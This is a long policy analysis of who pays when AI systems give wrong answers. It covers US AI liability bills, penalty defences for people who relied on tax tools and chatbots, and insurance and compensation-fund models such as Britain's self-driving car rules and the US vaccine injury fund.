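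The comparison is only partly reassuring. The insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories lost money when it approved something dangerous, but if developers can choose and pay their own verifier, a lenient one may attract more business. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that state and federal proposals could grant liability safe harbours without securing meaningful governance in return.

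A certificate may also cover the wrong risk. A verifier that checks whether a chatbot is safe for children does not learn whether it quotes refund rules correctly. If certification brings any legal protection, it should apply only to the kind of harm the verifier tested for.

### The case for immunity

The main argument for the RISE Act, set out in its findings, is that uncertainty about liability slows the adoption of useful AI. This concern is reasonable because a developer may have to pay for the harm its product does but does not receive the full value of the good it does.

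Suppose 1,000 clinics use a tool that prevents 100 serious medication errors a year and causes 10. If each error costs a patient $300,000, the tool prevents $30 million of harm a year and causes $3 million. If the developer earns $2 million a year before claims and has to pay for all 10 errors, it would lose $1 million a year and might withdraw the tool. That would leave patients $27 million a year worse off.

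But the developer could also charge each clinic an extra $1,000 a year to cover the $1 million. That seems a small price for a tool that prevents so many errors, especially as the clinics would have had to pay for some of those errors themselves. The argument for immunity is strong only if clinics refuse to pay, or if the developer cannot predict its liability well enough to set a price. The second problem is more plausible while insurers have so few past claims to learn from.

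Supporters can also argue that the professional is better placed than the developer to catch a mistake, because she knows the client. For similar reasons, American law usually does not require a drug manufacturer that adequately warns doctors to warn patients as well. But a patient injured by a contaminated batch can still sue the manufacturer, whereas the RISE Act would protect a developer even when its product was badly made.

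Disclosure has some value of its own. A hospital could reject a tool whose developer admits it is unreliable for children's doses. The model card and specification would be public, so they would also help people who use the same chatbot at home.

### The case against it

Immunity would weaken a developer's reason to improve its product. Once a developer has disclosed that its tool gets 6% of difficult questions wrong, liability law would give it no reason to reduce that to 2%. Competition might give it one, but only if buyers read the disclosures and can compare them. Insurance creates a similar moral hazard, but an insurer can raise the premium or inspect the product.

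Disclosure does not correct the errors. A doctor who asks the tool 20 difficult questions a day will receive about six wrong answers in a five-day week. She may learn the error rate from the model card, but not which answers are wrong. If she has to check all 100, the tool saves her much less time.

Immunity also leaves some victims without compensation, as in the second and last rows of the table. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims already face an "impossible burden" of proof, because the evidence about design, training and safety is inside the developers' labs. The RISE Act would make some of that evidence public but bar many of the claims it could support.

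The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposes nearly the reverse of SB 3444. Its model legislation would make frontier developers liable, without proof of fault, for disasters that killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. Like SB 3444, this rule would not have affected the hotel customer. A companion proposal (Future of Life Institute, 2026) is more relevant to ordinary mistakes. It would treat a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model and void business contracts that pass its liability to others.

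The case against immunity seems stronger. Clearer rules could reduce uncertainty while keeping developers liable for carelessness, and a legislature could require disclosure without offering anything in return. Immunity does the least damage when a professional could easily have caught the mistake and has insurance that covers it.

### Bills that would widen liability

Several legislators want to make it easier to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Durbin argued that letting victims sue would force companies to design for safety (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

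Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) describes proposed legislation that would let individuals sue in federal court over defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Businesses that deploy AI could be liable if they modified or misused it, but could ask the court to drop them from the case if the developer was available and solvent. That would help a small travel agency, though it could leave its customer facing a much larger opponent.

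The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) objects that the bill's findings seem to draw on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided liability. That is a fair criticism of the findings, but a legislature can decide who should pay without waiting for a verdict. The bill has not become law.

The Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026) would cover any generative AI system and count financial injury as harm, so the hotel customer's $600 loss could qualify, unlike under the EU's new directive. She would still have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. For a design claim, she would also have to show that a feasible alternative design would have reduced the risk, which could require an expert who charges far more than $600.

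H.792 seems to contain a drafting mistake. In a design case, the claimant has to prove that the developer "accounted for" intended uses and foreseeable unintended ones. Read literally, this requires the claimant to prove that the developer was careful, so the drafters presumably meant that the developer had failed to account for those uses.

H.792 also has a safe harbour. A court would presume that a product was not defective if the developer had tested it, reduced foreseeable risks as far as possible, disclosed the remaining ones and kept a detailed data sheet, among other conditions. This is better for consumers than the RISE Act, because the developer has to reduce risks as well as describe them, and the victim can still rebut the presumption. The bill was introduced in 2026 with a proposed start date of 1 July.

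Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, released in March 2026, is the congressional draft most useful to a consumer with a purely financial loss. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for harms that include financial loss. The draft would make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, which could void the $100 caps in chatbot terms. It would also repeal Section 230 after two years. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the law firm wrote about it.

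Representative Lori Trahan released another discussion draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, on 7 October. It would make developers responsible for harm by AI agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as making lawsuits by third parties easier. The draft could help a shop if somebody else's agent deleted its records, but it is less clear that it would help a user whose own agent booked a $310 room.

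Other federal proposals focus on larger dangers. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have a bill that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. In September, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty to design AI with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text. Depending on the wording, such a law could block state bills like Vermont's without giving consumers anything in their place.

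The Trump administration also favours liability, but under existing law. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". That view is hard to reconcile with immunity for developers. Existing law leaves gaps, however. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and "no one could be liable".

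The RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and plan to propose AI legislation in the new Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*. The legislation may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, but President Trump could veto it.

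## Are people protected when they rely on wrong automated advice about the law?

The RISE Act would protect the company that supplied a wrong answer, but a safe harbour can also protect the person who relied on it. Someone who breaks a rule by following legal advice from a government chatbot, tax software or ChatGPT may face a penalty on top of whatever they already owed. US tax law offers one of the better chances of a defence, though a successful defence usually removes only the penalty, not the tax.

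### Simple answers to complicated law

In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) studied the tools that US federal agencies use to answer the public's legal questions. They found that these tools often present complicated law as if it were simple, which they call "simplexity". Officials they interviewed said the tools gave only answers that staff had approved in advance, so the problems mostly came from what the answers left out.

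The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, has an Interactive Tax Assistant that asks a taxpayer a fixed series of questions and then displays an answer. Officials said it received over 2.5 million visits in a typical year. It was often accurate on simple matters such as filing deadlines, but Blank and Osofsky found that it could be too generous or too strict on harder ones:

- A car salesman asks whether he can deduct the cost of a business degree. After some yes-or-no questions, the assistant tells him he can. It does not mention that the IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, with mixed results.
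- The parents of a college swimmer ask whether her scholarship is taxable. They answer that she has to compete and help with fundraising, and the assistant tells them it is. It never asks whether she would lose the scholarship if she could not compete, although a 1977 IRS ruling makes this crucial.

In both examples, the assistant gave a definite answer without asking for facts that mattered, though neither example is perfect. The first works better for someone who is self-employed, because most employees have been unable to deduct such costs since 2018. The assistant may have been right about the swimmer, because she had to stay healthy enough to compete.

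The immigration service's chatbot, Emma, had a similar weakness. When asked whether permanent residents could leave the country for eight months, it answered that trips of less than a year usually do not affect their status, but it did not warn that an absence of more than six months can delay citizenship. A traveller who relied on that answer could lose time towards citizenship without facing a fine, so a defence against penalties would not help her.

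Officials saw little need to worry about such cases. One told the researchers that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate".

### The penalty and the tax

Suppose a self-employed consultant deducts $30,000 in business school fees because the IRS's assistant told her she could, which reduces her tax by $9,000. If the IRS later disallows the deduction, she owes the $9,000 plus interest. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties* explains that the IRS can also add a 20% penalty for negligence, which in her case is $1,800. A successful reliance defence would save her only the penalty.

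This is fair if she had already paid the fees when she asked, because she would have owed the tax anyway. But if she enrolled because of the answer, the defence does not cover her loss, and she is unlikely to recover it from the government. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder lost six months of disability benefits after an official gave him outdated advice about how much he could earn. The Supreme Court held that wrong advice could not entitle him to money that the statute did not allow.

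Penalty relief does not help someone who overpays. If the swimmer's parents wrongly reported her scholarship as income, she would have to claim a refund, generally within three years of filing, and the family might never discover the mistake.

Taxpayers have the strongest protection from penalties when they rely on written advice. Under section 6404(f) of the tax code, the IRS must remove a penalty caused by wrong written advice from one of its officers or employees. The taxpayer must have asked a specific question in writing, supplied adequate and accurate information, and reasonably relied on the reply. An answer from the Interactive Tax Assistant does not fit this rule well, because software is not an officer or employee. A taxpayer could argue that IRS staff wrote the answer in advance, but she still chose from a menu instead of writing to them.

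The IRS also publishes answers to frequently asked questions. Under the IRS's *General overview of taxpayer reliance on guidance published in the Internal Revenue Bulletin and FAQs*, a taxpayer who reasonably relied on these answers in good faith will not owe a negligence penalty, even if the IRS later changes them. Answers that the IRS issues in a fact sheet linked to a news release also count as legal authority for another penalty defence. But if an answer is wrong, the taxpayer still owes whatever tax the law requires.

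The IRS applies the same approach to reliance on its forms, instructions and web pages. Its overview does not mention chatbots or the Interactive Tax Assistant, but the assistant is on the IRS website, so the rule for web pages arguably covers it. The IRS could object that those pages give general information, whereas the assistant responds to a taxpayer's own facts. It would be odd, though, to give taxpayers less protection because an answer seemed specific to their situation.

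*The Inequity of Informal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2022) argued that people who rely on the IRS's informal guidance have almost no protection from penalties. That now looks too pessimistic, but the paper's comparison with richer taxpayers is still useful. Someone with a lawyer can rely on statutes and regulations, take the most favourable position available, and avoid penalties by meeting a fairly low standard of reasonableness.

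### Blaming the software

Taxpayers who blame commercial software have had mixed results. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025), a law firm's article, cites *Bunney v. Commissioner*, in which the Tax Court held that TurboTax is only as good as the information entered. In *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest*, a 2025 case about a company's missing reports of large cash payments, the court rejected the IRS's assertion that a software malfunction can never excuse a penalty. The company still lost because, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures*, it had not shown that its employees entered the information correctly.

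Jiaxing Huang, a Californian taxpayer, got further in *Huang v. United States of America* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Her parents, who lived abroad, gave her money to help her move to the United States and buy a house. She did not report the gifts because TurboTax told her that recipients don't have to report money "no matter how much or how little", which is wrong for large gifts from abroad. When she discovered the rule in 2018, she promptly filed the missing forms, and the IRS charged her about $91,000 in penalties. It later counted one penalty twice by mistake, then reduced the total to $36,495.50. She paid this and then sued for a refund.

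The government asked the judge to dismiss her claim at the start. He refused because her inexperience, the obscurity of the rule and her reliance on TurboTax could plausibly amount to reasonable cause. She also had a screenshot of the software's advice. He did not decide whether she should win. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS's Penalty Policy for Foreign Gifts Discourages Compliance* notes that it remains unclear when TurboTax's information can count as professional advice.

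A taxpayer who cites reliance on a human adviser as a defence usually has to show that the adviser was competent, that she gave the adviser accurate information, and that she relied on the advice in good faith. Huang argued that TurboTax was effectively a competent professional. A court in the same district had rejected a TurboTax defence in 2018, but only after considering the evidence. The Tax Court accepted good-faith reliance on software in *Olsen* (2011), but that was a summary opinion, which does not set a precedent.

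The same court considered a similar penalty in *Zhang v. Internal Revenue Service*. Jinming Zhang filed her return with TurboTax and did not report $287,108 in wedding gifts from her family in China. The IRS charged her 25% of that, or $71,777, and later reduced the penalty by a fifth. In May 2026, the judge dismissed three of her challenges, but the IRS conceded that her reasonable-cause claim should proceed.

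Zhang may have a weaker case than Huang. The judge did not mention any wrong advice from TurboTax in the order. Zhang had also studied for a master's degree in accounting, and a taxpayer's education can affect whether her reliance was reasonable.

Both women could recover the whole penalty if they win. The recipient of a foreign gift generally owes no income tax on it, so only the penalty for not reporting it, plus interest, is at stake. Intuit's TurboTax guarantee may not help either of them, because it covers calculation errors.

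### Relying on a general AI chatbot

No published decision appears to have addressed yet whether a taxpayer can avoid a penalty because she relied on ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. The Tax Court dealt with AI in *Clinco* (2026), but the Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* explains that the AI problem there was invented legal citations.

A taxpayer would probably struggle to persuade a court that ChatGPT was a competent professional, especially as OpenAI tells users in its terms not to treat it as a substitute for one. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an organisation within the IRS that helps taxpayers, also warns people not to rely solely on AI in *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024). The article cites a Washington Post test in which two tax companies' chatbots gave inaccurate or irrelevant answers to as many as half of 16 complex questions. The IRS could use such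 warnings as evidence that the taxpayer's reliance on ChatGPT was unreasonable.

She might do better to present the conversation as evidence of her own effort. Under the tax regulations, effort is generally the most important factor in deciding whether she had reasonable cause, and an honest misunderstanding of the law can sometimes qualify. She has a decent argument if she gave the chatbot all the facts and then checked its answer on the IRS website, but not if she asked one vague question and accepted the most convenient answer.

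Gray Reed raises the harder question of a client whose accountant relied on AI. The client seems to have a better defence, because she paid a professional to use judgement and may not have known the accountant was using AI.

The table summarises how these rules would probably apply to a taxpayer who underpaid because of wrong advice.

| Source of the advice | Does she still owe the tax? | Can she avoid the penalty? |
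|---|---|---|
| An IRS employee's written reply | Yes | Yes, if she meets the conditions |
| An IRS web page or published answer | Yes | Yes, if her reliance was reasonable |
| The Interactive Tax Assistant | Yes | Probably, but the IRS has not clearly said so |
| An accountant | Yes | Often |
| Tax software | Yes | Possibly |
| A general AI chatbot | Yes | Doubtful without other evidence of care |

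### Proposals for government tools

Blank and Osofsky would give users more protection when an agency gives everyone the same answer, as Emma did about travel. A user who reasonably relied on the answer could hold the agency to it, unless the answer conflicted with formal law. That exception removes much of the benefit, because an agency could still enforce a clear rule against someone it had misled. The proposal would help mostly where the law is unsettled or officials have discretion.

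If the answer depends on what the user entered, as with the Interactive Tax Assistant, they would allow only a defence against penalties. The consultant would still owe $9,000 in tax but not the $1,800 penalty.

They also want agencies to date their answers, let users download a record of the conversation, and keep a public archive of changes. At the time of their study, no federal agency published such an archive for its automated tools. Without one, a taxpayer who did not take a screenshot may be unable to prove what the assistant told her.

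The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedures, commissioned the research but adopted a weaker position. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) recommends that users be able to get a dated record. It recommends only that agencies "consider whether" good-faith reliance should be a defence against penalties, and that they announce their position prominently.

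An agency could follow this recommendation by telling users that they rely on its chatbot at their own risk. This warning is better than silence, but it could weaken a user's defence by making her reliance look less reasonable.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners. Unlike the federal tools in Blank and Osofsky's study, it used generative AI. The city advertised "actionable and trusted information", according to Allen's *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*. But an investigation by the news organisations The Markup and The City found that the chatbot told employers they could take some of their workers' tips and advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot*.

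The city kept the chatbot online, but by April 2024 it was telling website visitors to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It’s Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024). Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot unusable and decided to shut it down, partly to save money (The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to break the law* (2026)).

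If a café owner followed the chatbot's advice and kept $12,000 of her waiters' tips, they could claim the money back despite the chatbot's mistake. New York law can also make her pay the same amount again, unless she proves that she had a good-faith basis for believing she was complying. The chatbot's answer might save her from this second payment, especially if she asked before the city added its warning.

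She would have more reason to feel cheated if the city itself fined her. Suppose the chatbot told her she could refuse cash, which city law generally forbids, and the city then fined her $1,000. New York courts rarely stop a public body from enforcing a law, even when that body gave wrong advice about it. She could ask for leniency but could not count on it.

A business owner who relied on the city's chatbot might have a clearer defence if she were charged with a crime. New York's penal law protects people who rely on an official interpretation of a law by the body responsible for administering or enforcing it. She would have to show that the chatbot's answer was official, and the city's disclaimer makes that harder. The city also isn't responsible for administering or enforcing every state and federal law she might ask about.

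In *Moffatt*, Air Canada could honour its chatbot's promise with its own money, but the city cannot give employers permission to keep their waiters' tips. Any protection for the café owner should therefore cover only penalties, and the waiters should still be able to claim their tips.

### Does protecting users reward carelessness?

Critics could object that a reliance defence encourages people to stop checking the law, or to manipulate a tool until it gives the answer they want. Blank and Osofsky give the example of a taxpayer who enters the cost of some equipment but ignores the requirement that the equipment be for a business. They would therefore require reliance to be reasonable, and note that taxpayers must sometimes disclose what they relied on before they can use a penalty defence. A downloaded record would also show whether the taxpayer had entered false information.

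Making every user check the advice is also expensive. If 5,000 taxpayers receive the same wrong answer and each pays an accountant $200 to review it, they spend $1 million, while the IRS might be able to correct the answer for $10,000. But the IRS has little financial reason to correct it, because the taxpayers bear the cost of the mistake and the government may even collect penalties from them. Many people also cannot afford an adviser. More than three-quarters of the Tax Court's cases involve people who represent themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers* (2026).

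This argument is weaker for generative AI, because an agency cannot approve every answer in advance. But it can test the chatbot on common questions before launch and correct the errors that users report. For example, New York could have tested its chatbot on the questions about tips and housing vouchers that journalists later asked.

A second objection is that the state should not be bound by its own mistakes. This is persuasive if honouring a wrong answer would cancel a tax or take away somebody else's rights, but much less so if it would only cancel a penalty. Cancelling the penalty leaves the law unchanged, and the consultant still pays the $9,000.

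The more serious risk is that agencies would respond by closing their tools or filling them with caveats, and officials told Blank and Osofsky that users already ignore long answers. If the IRS had to forgo the consultant's $9,000 in tax whenever its assistant was wrong, it might well decide the assistant was not worth the risk. Forgoing only the $1,800 penalty would cost it much less and still give it a reason to correct the answer.

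## Could compulsory insurance or a compensation fund do better?

Relief from a penalty does not repay money that a misled person has already lost. To recover it, she usually has to prove somebody is liable, and then hope they can pay. Under some laws on other dangers, an insurer or a fund pays the victim first, and any argument about blame comes later or not at all. Britain has a rule like this for self-driving cars, and the United States has had a vaccine injury fund since 1988.

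### Britain's rule for self-driving cars

Compulsory motor insurance pays what a careless driver owes to other people. If a car drives itself into a cyclist, there may be no careless driver, and the cyclist would have to show that somebody built the car or its software badly. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for any resulting death, injury or property damage. The cyclist has to show that the car at least partly caused the accident, but not what went wrong inside it.

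The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. Recovering it is the hard part of the case, and the insurer has lawyers and engineers to do it. If the insurer recovers more than it paid, the victim gets the difference.

An insurer cannot use its policy wording to avoid paying, except in two cases involving software. If the policyholder makes a software change that her policy forbids, or ignores an update that she should know is critical to safety, and this directly causes a crash, the policy can exclude her own injuries. The insurer must still pay victims who are not insured under the policy, but it may be able to recover the money from her. She also gets nothing if the accident was entirely due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

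The act covers only physical harm and not damage to the car itself. If the car takes its passenger to the wrong airport, she cannot claim under the act for the missed flight.

### Following one crash

Suppose a woman is reading in her self-driving car when it fails to detect a cyclist at a junction and hits him. His injury claim is worth £80,000 and his ruined bicycle £2,000. She breaks her wrist, for which a court would award £10,000.

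The Department for Transport's 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, explains that the insurer needs to know whether the car was driving itself because this affects who gets paid. Here the self-driving system was on, so the insurer pays £92,000 in total and then tries to prove that a defect caused the crash. The table shows this result and three variations.

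| Situation | Cyclist receives | Woman receives | Who finally bears the insurer's payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system was on | £82,000 | £10,000 | The manufacturer if the insurer proves a defect, otherwise the insurer |
| The system was on, but the cyclist was 25% to blame | £61,500 | £10,000 | The same |
| The system was on, but the crash happened because she had ignored a critical update | £82,000 | £0, if her policy excludes this | Possibly the woman |
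| The system was off, and she drove carelessly | £82,000 | £0, unless she bought injury cover | The insurer |

All this depends on the car's data. The department is considering making companies keep the relevant records for 39 months, which covers the three years victims have to bring an injury claim plus three months to retrieve the data. It may also require companies to share the data with insurers. The department is working with the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which already pays victims of uninsured drivers, on a way to compensate victims of uninsured automated vehicles.

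### A rule without any cars

The insurer-first rule took effect in April 2021, but only for vehicles on an official list. In May 2026 the government's page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* still showed no vehicles. No insurer could therefore have paid a claim under the rule in its first five years, and nobody knows how easily insurers will recover their money from manufacturers.

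The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* keeps the insurer's liability but replaces the list with a system for authorising vehicles. Licensed companies will be responsible for how an authorised car drives, and the person in the driver's seat will be immune from criminal liability for its driving. The government plans to implement the act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* page. *Accelerating automated vehicles*, an article by the law firm Burges Salmon, suggests that a wider rollout could follow in the second half of that year.

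Part of the UK's self-driving regime is already in force. Companies have been able to apply for permits to run driverless taxi and bus services since 15 May 2026, and applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later (Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026)). Pilot vehicles must be on the 2018 act's list (Mondaq's *Self-driving vehicles take to the road*), so the insurer-first rule should apply to them.

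Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, but with a human driver who is legally responsible for each journey. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator in the city had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee noted in *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that fully driverless passenger services had not yet launched anywhere in Europe.

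### What the European Parliament wanted

The European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission to consider making the producers or owners of certain robots buy insurance, as car owners do, with a fund to compensate victims when there was no insurance. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into the fund might have their liability limited in return. Each robot would have a registration number so that anyone it harmed could find the right fund.

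The resolution also raised the possibility of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. This alone would not have helped victims, because a robot has no money to compensate them unless somebody provides it.

Parliament abandoned that idea in its next attempt, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). This included a complete draft regulation, under which the operator of a listed high-risk AI system would be liable without proof of fault and would have to carry insurance. The draft capped total compensation for everyone harmed by the same operation of the system at €2 million for death or injury, and €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses. If a driverless bus injured ten passengers and each had losses of €400,000, each would get €200,000.

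The operator of any other AI system would have been liable unless it could prove that it had taken proper care. This rule would have covered most chatbots and made negligence much easier to establish. But the hotel customer would probably still have lost. The draft covered financial loss only when it resulted from "significant immaterial harm", meaning considerable detriment to someone's personal interests, and a $600 booking is unlikely to qualify.

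Members approved the 2020 resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. Neither resolution became law, because Parliament can only ask the Commission to propose legislation. The Commission instead proposed the new product liability rules and the AI Liability Directive, neither of which required insurance.

Insurance Europe, the insurers' trade body, objected to a blanket compulsory scheme, according to EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017). The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* describes a reply to the 2017 request, which pointed out that existing EU laws on machinery and product safety already applied to robots. In its 2020 resolution, Parliament accepted that insurers lacked data on AI risks and that compulsory cover could become prohibitively expensive. It also rejected an EU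 fund paid for with public money, but encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for disasters that far exceeded the caps.

### How the American vaccine fund works

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program relies on a tax-financed trust fund instead of insurers. Congress created the program in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market and threatened the supply of childhood vaccines. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, so they pay $2.25 in tax on each dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

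An injured person files a claim against the government, not the manufacturer, and a specialist judge called a special master decides it. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless. An official table lists certain injuries and the period in which each must appear. If somebody has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a measles vaccine, for example, the special master presumes the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For an injury outside the table, she has to prove causation herself, usually with medical experts. To qualify, an injury must generally have effects that last more than six months.

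By 2025 the programme had paid roughly $5 billion to about 12,000 people, an average of just over $400,000. Awards for shoulder injuries are often below $100,000, while a child who needs lifelong care can receive millions. The fund limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000 but also pays for medical care and lost earnings. It normally pays claimants' legal fees too, even if they lose, as long as the claim was reasonable. Special masters have rejected about half of the claims they have decided.

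The law sets a target of 240 days for the programme to decide a case, but two or three years is common and difficult cases take longer. This is partly because the law allows only eight special masters.

In return for this easier route, claimants give up much of their right to sue. They generally have to apply to the fund first, and anyone who accepts an award can no longer sue the manufacturer. A claimant who rejects the result can go to court, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that she cannot argue that the vaccine's design was defective. The RISE Act would take away a similar claim from some victims of AI mistakes without giving them a fund.

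No-fault funds are not always generous. Claims over Covid-19 vaccines go to a different federal programme, which has a one-year deadline and does not pay for lawyers. By 2025 it had received more than 10,000 such claims and paid only a few dozen.

### Nuclear accidents and government backstops

American nuclear power combines compulsory insurance with a cap on liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of cover from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. Across around 95 reactors, that could raise another $15 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond this, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

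This works partly because many reactors share the cost. If three large AI developers had to raise $15 billion in the same way, each would owe $5 billion. They would probably also share some weaknesses.

Trout and colleagues still think that AI catastrophes will need something similar. Their suggestions include a mutual insurer owned by developers, bonds whose investors lose money in a disaster, and government backstops. They cite the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks, when the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction and grounded aircraft. Congress responded in 2002 by agreeing to share insurers' future losses from terrorism. A public backstop is much harder to justify when an AI misstates refund rules, since taxpayers would be paying for promises that companies could check themselves.

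### Proposals for medical AI and chatbots

No-fault compensation for AI mistakes has attracted the most interest in medicine. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021), Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett argue that AI strengthens the case for it, because patients will struggle to show whether a doctor, a hospital or a developer was at fault. New Zealand and the Nordic countries already compensate many medical injuries without having to establish who was careless. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (Maliha and colleagues, 2021) includes special no-fault systems among its options for the United States.

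Olivia and Gábor Erdélyi's *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (2020) proposes a broader scheme of guarantee funds, paid for at least partly by the industry, to compensate people whose claims are very difficult or impossible to win in court. For chatbots, the closest proposal is Amir and colleagues' plan to replace litigation over AI legal help with insurance. None of these appears to have become law.

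A medical fund could use a table like the vaccine programme's. The fund might presume, for example, that an AI's renewal of a blood thinner caused a bleeding ulcer if the AI renewed it despite the patient's report of black stools and the bleeding began within 90 days. The man in the Doctronic example could then claim his $40,000 without proving malpractice.

The difficulty would be setting the levy. If one renewal in 100,000 led to a $40,000 claim, the fund would need 40 cents per renewal, which is affordable on a $4 service. If the rate were one in 1,000, the fund would need $40 per renewal. Doctronic's pilot is far too small to show which rate is closer to the truth.

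### What carries over to a wrong answer?

The British rule's best feature is that the victim does not have to find out who caused the error. A travel agency's customer should not have to establish whether the agency or its software supplier was to blame, and a law could make one of them repay her and then dispute liability with the other. *Moffatt* came close to this result without a special statute, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

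The rest of the model is harder to copy. A crash leaves a damaged car, an injured person and a record of whether the system was on. A chatbot's log records what it told the customer, but not whether she believed it or what she would otherwise have done. Some customers would also try to trick a chatbot into making a promise if they knew an insurer had to honour it.

Checking small claims can cost more than paying them. The chatbot that was right 92% of the time cost 480 customers $72,000 in a year. If all of them claimed and an insurer or fund spent $200 investigating each claim, the investigations would cost $96,000.

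Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. When Britain extended motor insurance to automated vehicles, insurers had a century of motor claims to learn from. Many insurers are now trying to exclude generative AI from their policies, so a law requiring every deployer to have cover would let insurers decide who could run a chatbot. A café whose chatbot only gives its opening hours would also have to buy a policy it hardly needs. Compulsory cover makes more sense for AI that can injure people or empty a bank account, especially if the company behind it is small.

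Compulsory insurance that copied the British definition of damage would still pay the hotel customer nothing, because that definition leaves out purely financial losses.

### A levy, an ombudsman or automatic refunds?

A levy would make AI suppliers pay into a fund, as vaccine manufacturers do. Its main advantage is that victims could still claim after a supplier went out of business. But it would be an expensive way to compensate people for small financial losses. The 92% chatbot answers 120,000 questions a year, so investigating and paying all 480 claims would require a levy of $1.40 per question. If only one in 20 of those customers claimed, seven cents would be enough, but the other 456 would get nothing. A flat levy would also charge the supplier of an accurate chatbot as much per question as the supplier of an inaccurate one, unless the fund adjusted the rate to each supplier's record.

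An ombudsman decides complaints without the cost of a court case. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is free for consumers, and a bank must obey a decision that the customer accepts. The service can already hear complaints from customers misled by a bank's chatbot, but not by a hotel's. After the first few cases each year, the business pays a fee for each complaint, recently about £650, even if it wins.

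That fee reverses the problem Joe had with his $50 flight, because refunding a small sum is now cheaper for the business than defending the case. It will sometimes lead a business to pay a bad claim, which seems acceptable if the sums are small. The larger weakness is that an ombudsman helps only people who realise something went wrong and bother to complain.

Automatic refunds can reach customers who don't claim. Most large British broadband companies pay customers roughly £10 a day, without waiting for a claim, when they take more than two working days to restore a lost connection. They can do this because they know when a line is down. A travel agency could compare its chatbot's answers about cancellation with the terms of each booking, and repay anyone who cancelled after a wrong answer. If it found that the chatbot had misstated a rule, it could search its logs for every other customer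 who had received the same answer.

| Scheme | Who pays? | Where it works best | What happens to the hotel customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and fund | All suppliers | Serious injuries, or suppliers that have failed | She may get $600, but checking her claim is expensive |
| Ombudsman | The business, plus a case fee | Disputed losses that are too small for a court | She probably gets $600 if she complains |
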